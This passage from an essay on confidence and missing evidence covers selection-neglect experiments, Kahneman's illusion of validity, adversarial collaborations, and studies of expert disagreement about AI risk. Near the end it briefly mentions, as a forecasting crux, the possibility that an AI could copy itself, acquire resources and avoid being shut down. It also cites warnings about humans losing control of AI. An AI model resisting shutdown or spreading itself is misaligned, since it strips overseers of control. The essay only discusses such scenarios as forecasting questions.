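Later work suggests some people follow this default even when they know evidence is missing. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each to the urn before drawing the next. It showed every red ball drawn but only one in ten of the blue ones, and the student guessed how many red balls the urn held.

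This rule makes red balls heavily overrepresented in what the student sees. With 40 red balls in the urn, five draws yield an average of 2 red and 3 blue. The student sees an average of 2 red and 0.3 blue, so about 87% of the visible balls are red. Even with only 10 red balls in the urn, about 53% of the visible balls are red.

Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 red balls 31% of the time, close to the true rate of one in three. The figure was 53% among students who knew only that some draws were hidden, and 57% among those who heard nothing about hidden draws, so the general warning made little difference to the guesses. All three groups were about equally confident and grew more so as the rounds went on, although many students were seeing samples that were almost entirely red from an urn that could not be more than 60% red.

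López-Pérez and colleagues conclude that people may well notice a selection problem but ignore it because they don't know its form. In Enke's explanation, the hidden evidence never comes to mind. Both could be right, since Enke's participants knew the selection rule and only had to think of using it, while students given a vague warning had nothing definite to calculate with. Laziness does not explain the urn results well, because the more reflective students, as measured by a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, followed the "what you see" rule more closely than the others.

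Selection neglect also appears when people learn from one another. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in an investment game where players could see other people's outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. Sophisticated investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the visible results make projects in general look better than they are.

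### When confidence deserves trust

If confidence mostly reflects coherence, an expert may feel confident simply because their story is coherent. Kahneman first noticed this in himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He and a colleague watched groups of eight officer candidates try to cross a six-foot wall with a long log, without letting the log touch the ground or the wall. They noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper, then predicted how each man would do as an officer. When their observations of a candidate formed a consistent picture, they felt completely sure of their prediction.

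Every few months Kahneman and his colleagues learned how the cadets they had assessed were doing at officer school, and found that their forecasts had been little better than guesses. The next day they watched a new group and felt as sure as ever. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity, in which people stay confident in a judgment even though they know such judgments predict poorly. He compares it to the optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after a person has measured them.

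The episode supports the claim about confidence better than the claim about missing evidence, though Kahneman treats it as a clear case of WYSIATI. The assessors knew their record, but it did not figure in the story they formed about each candidate. The feedback also had a selection problem, since the school could report only on men it had admitted, not on those the assessors had ruled out.

In 1955 Kahneman redesigned the army's interview for new recruits. Interviewers now asked factual questions about six traits, one at a time, and scored each trait before moving on. The total score predicted performance much better than the old overall impressions had. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving a score. To his surprise, this intuitive score predicted performance as well as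 the six ratings combined. The fixed list of topics left less to chance than an open conversation would, so these intuitions rested on fuller evidence.

Some intuitions are excellent without such a procedure. The psychologist Gary Klein watched fire commanders choose a good plan within moments, without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Kahneman agreed that such skill is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind, much as seeing a face brings a name to mind. Nurses in one neonatal unit could tell that a baby was developing a serious infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how they knew.

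Recognition only works if there are patterns to learn and the person has had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to set the expert's confidence aside and ask about the expert's history:

- Is the environment regular, with cues that reliably indicate what will happen?
- Has the expert had long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear?

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because good bets win more often over time, even though any one of them may lose. Share prices are not regular in this way, since traders have already acted on whatever public information could predict them. Kahneman analysed eight years of results for about 25 investment advisers, correlating their rankings in every pair of years. The average of the 28 correlations was .01, so an adviser's ranking in one year barely predicted their ranking in another, though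 the firm paid bonuses as if it did.

Practice needs enough feedback of the right kind. Enke's participants did no better after six rounds in which they learned the true average each time. Anaesthetists see the effects of their decisions within minutes, while radiologists rarely find out what they missed. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor checked his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

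These conditions apply to particular tasks more than to whole professions. A psychotherapist sees immediate reactions to what she says, and can become very good at anticipating a patient's next remark. She learns much less about how patients fare a year later, but may feel just as sure when she predicts it. Klein thought the experts he had studied, such as engineers and weather forecasters, were better at recognising where their competence ended, because their mistakes were obvious and had direct consequences. Kahneman had mostly studied people whose mistakes were discovered late or never. But both agreed that confidence alone is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

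Quick and clear feedback can still be incomplete. An employer soon finds out how the people she hired are doing, but usually hears nothing about the applicants she turned away, some of whom might have done better. To judge her hiring decisions, she has to account for the rejected applicants, just as Enke's participants had to account for the numbers they could not see.

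## Adversarial collaboration and confidence about AI

An employer rarely hears about the applicants she rejected, but in a scientific dispute, opponents of a theory have a reason to look for the missing evidence against it. Kahneman wanted to use this motive through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree settle the terms of a test in advance and do the research together.

Kahneman meant adversarial collaboration to replace what he called "angry science", the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In his 2022 lecture, he described these exchanges as contests in which each side tries to embarrass the other. Critics summarise a caricature of their opponent's position, refute its weakest argument and declare victory, and hardly anyone concedes a point. He disliked how he felt in these fights so much that he stopped answering hostile papers and refused to review manuscripts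 that made him angry, which Tversky thought irresponsible.

### The Linda dispute

One of Kahneman's first adversarial collaborations concerned an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. In the early 1980s Tversky and Kahneman found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They argued that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group and use that to answer the question about probability.

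The German psychologist Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording misled people, because "and" can add two groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description, and a separate group of 30 judged each description. The average answer was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

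Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle the matter in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which cannot mean the two groups added together. He predicted that the error would disappear with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The table shows average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description, with different students judging each one.

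| Description | Experiment 1: one unrelated category added | Experiment 2: nothing added | Experiment 3: five categories added, all ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| With "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| With "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right about "and are" in the first experiment. But the error also appeared with "who are", which neither man had expected, and it did not appear for a second invented character, James. Hertwig then designed the second experiment and Kahneman the third, and each result supported its designer's prediction.

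Both made concessions, but they explained the pattern differently. Hertwig pointed out that the added categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged, so a researcher could produce or remove the error by choosing what to add. Kahneman thought that comparing categories encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while a single description encouraged them to analyse the words. He admitted that he came up with this explanation only after a result that completely surprised him. According to *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues again found the error for Linda but not for James, and did not support Hertwig's explanation.

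The work had sometimes been unpleasant, because both men wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. The protocol that Mellers and colleagues published includes rules that they thought would have helped:

- A trusted arbiter coordinates the work, settles disagreements and controls the data.
- Each side says beforehand which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter records the answers, so that nobody can later misremember them.
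- Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more.
- They publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. If one side pulls out, the arbiter may publish with the other.
- They work quickly and to deadlines, since "delay is likely to breed discord".

They presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) a few months later acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used a similar one.

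### The 15 extra IQ points

The rule about a further study for each side reflects something Kahneman had noticed about 20 years earlier, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about how to explain a visual effect they were studying. He suggested settling the question by experiment before a conference talk they were due to give. He would design a study, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The results came out as he had predicted, but within minutes, Kahneman recalled, Treisman would find a convincing reason why they fitted her theory after all, as if she had gained 15 IQ points. Eventually she designed a test of his theory. The result went against him, and he explained it away just as quickly.

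Kahneman did not think either of them was being dishonest. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to what it predicts. To reconcile the theory with an unwelcome result, they would need an extra assumption that is hard to think of in advance, so they concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it, which makes the assumption much easier to find. What they can see limits their judgment in both cases. Beforehand they overlook ways their theory could survive, and afterwards they may forget how unlikely the assumption had seemed.

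Some made-up numbers show how much that second mistake can matter. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, and one gives a certain result an 80% chance. The other gives it an 80% chance if an extra assumption holds and a 5% chance if it doesn't, and its supporter would have put the assumption at one in ten. Overall, the second theory gave the result a chance of

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.125$$

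After the result, the probability of this theory should fall from 50% to 0.125/(0.125 + 0.8), or about 14%. A supporter who treats the assumption as having been part of the theory all along will think the result was 80% likely under both theories, and will stay at 50%. If the assumption had been given a 50% chance from the start, the right figure would be about 35%. A late explanation can therefore be a fair defence, but only to the extent that it was plausible before the result.

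Kahneman therefore expected few collaborations to change the minds of those involved. He valued them partly because the adversaries always ended up on friendlier terms. He also believed that researchers unknowingly choose experiments that are likely to favour their own theory, and that an opponent will push for the ones they would have avoided. Other people are also watching, and in his view everyone except perhaps the theorist eventually sees whether a theory is improving under challenge or its defenders are just making more excuses. Researchers on behavioural priming never conceded, but students learned not to stake their careers on it.

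### Three later collaborations

In one case, both sides did revise their claims. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found the plateau only among the least happy 15–20% of people. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions on which most people scored near the maximum, so their scale could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not of happiness. Killingsworth had compared only averages, which hid the plateau in the unhappy group.

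This dispute was easier to settle than most because both findings were sound, so neither side had to reject its own data. In *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object that the new paper still treats a difference between richer and poorer people as an effect of money. Both sides had used the same kind of data, so neither had a particular reason to raise this objection.

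A much larger project tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, while global neuronal workspace theory gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. Supporters of both theories had agreed beforehand what would count as a pass or a fail, and neutral laboratories collected the data. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but they did not. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but the researchers generally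 found none.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They note that theorists could respond by changing the brain areas they propose while keeping the mathematical core of their theory, which is the kind of escape Treisman used to find. Kahneman had predicted in 2022 that the adversaries would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, although the project had always allowed rival interpretations.

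AI can now do some of the preparation for an adversarial collaboration. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe a 2026 project about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The project was not compared with a collaboration that didn't use AI, so the models may not have caused the convergence.

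### Judging people who forecast AI

All of these disputes concerned something researchers could measure within a few years. Nobody can run an experiment to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so people rely heavily on expert judgment. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked whether anyone could become expert at forecasting AI.

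Armstrong and colleagues took a list of task features from the psychologist James Shanteau. Experts do well on repetitive, predictable tasks that they can break into parts, and badly on unique ones where they disagree about what they are looking at. Armstrong and colleagues also drew on Kahneman and Klein's point that expert performance depends mainly on the task and drops sharply without quick, clear feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of the features that help experts do well. They recommend breaking the question into parts and building simple models, which reduces the reliance on overall impressions.

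Past forecasts looked as poor as this would suggest. Of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, more than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years later, and the failed predictions followed the same pattern. Armstrong and colleagues thought dates would be especially hard to predict if AI needed new ideas as well as steady work. They asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unsolved problem about prime numbers.

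Armstrong and colleagues also repeated a claim from a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published by the research group AI Impacts, traced this to a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had thought that one column identified experts, but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

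When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, 54% of those by researchers working on human-level AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside both groups and futurism. The groups do seem to differ, but this doesn't show which is more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to work on it. The original finding had matched what its authors expected from the theory of expertise, which may have made the mistake harder to notice.

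Kahneman took the risks of AI seriously. He was one of 25 authors, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, two months after his death. They warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, and that society's response fell far short of what rapid progress might require.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

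In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than superforecasters did. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to find out why the two groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

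Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the larger change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

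The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress produced no such finding. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

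The answer to a question can change both sides' estimates a lot without bringing them closer together. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25%, and would move to 35% if METR found these abilities and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts it at 1%, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. A positive finding would raise the sceptic's estimate more than fivefold but widen the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 29.5. A negative finding would narrow it to 9.5.

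These figures are consistent only if the first person thinks a positive finding is 60% likely and the second thinks it is 10% likely, because each person's possible future estimates have to average out to their current one. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, the gap between their future estimates would average at least 24 points. Two people can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

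Many of the best cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which fits Kahneman's view that people believe what those they trust believe. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see their peers changing their minds as a sign of surprising new evidence.

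The groups were closer on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

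### Knowing the other side's arguments

If WYSIATI had caused the disagreement, hearing the missing arguments should have reduced it, as it did in the school-merger study. But here each side could summarise the other's arguments well and still barely changed its views.

The summaries were incomplete. The first reason the concerned group gave for its own view was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics had left this out of their account of the concerned position. Still, ignorance of the other side's case can explain only a small part of such a large disagreement.

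The other half of WYSIATI, that confidence follows coherence, fits better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Each starting point makes a coherent story and affects how strong the opposing arguments seem. People reading about an unfamiliar school had no such story to defend.

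But people who reason well can also stay far apart if they start from different assumptions and the new evidence is weak, so the lack of movement doesn't prove that either side was biased. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, which probably left out anyone ordinary discussion would have persuaded. Another reader suspected the concerned group of bias, since being right would make AI safety researchers some of the most important people in history. But the superforecasters had less at stake and didn't change their views any more than the concerned group did.

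### What the record of forecasts can tell us

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the benchmark results that AI systems achieved.

This counts against the sceptics' assumption that change is usually slow, and it makes 2450 look late. It is weaker evidence on the other disagreements, such as whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The misses are also not independent, because someone who misjudges the overall pace of AI will get many benchmarks wrong at once. A long list of errors may therefore come from one large mistake.

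Kahneman and Klein treat skill as specific to a task, and predicting next year's test scores is a different task from predicting a catastrophe decades away. Forecasters get almost no feedback on the second task. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and a few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against a later one. If the concerned view implied a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the sceptical view almost none, reaching 2030 safely would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1 to 0.98.

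The questions due to resolve by 2030 are more useful, because participants said in 2023 how each answer would affect their view of the long-term risk. If METR finds an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics may well think of good reasons why this matters less than they had expected, but anyone can compare those reasons with what they wrote beforehand.
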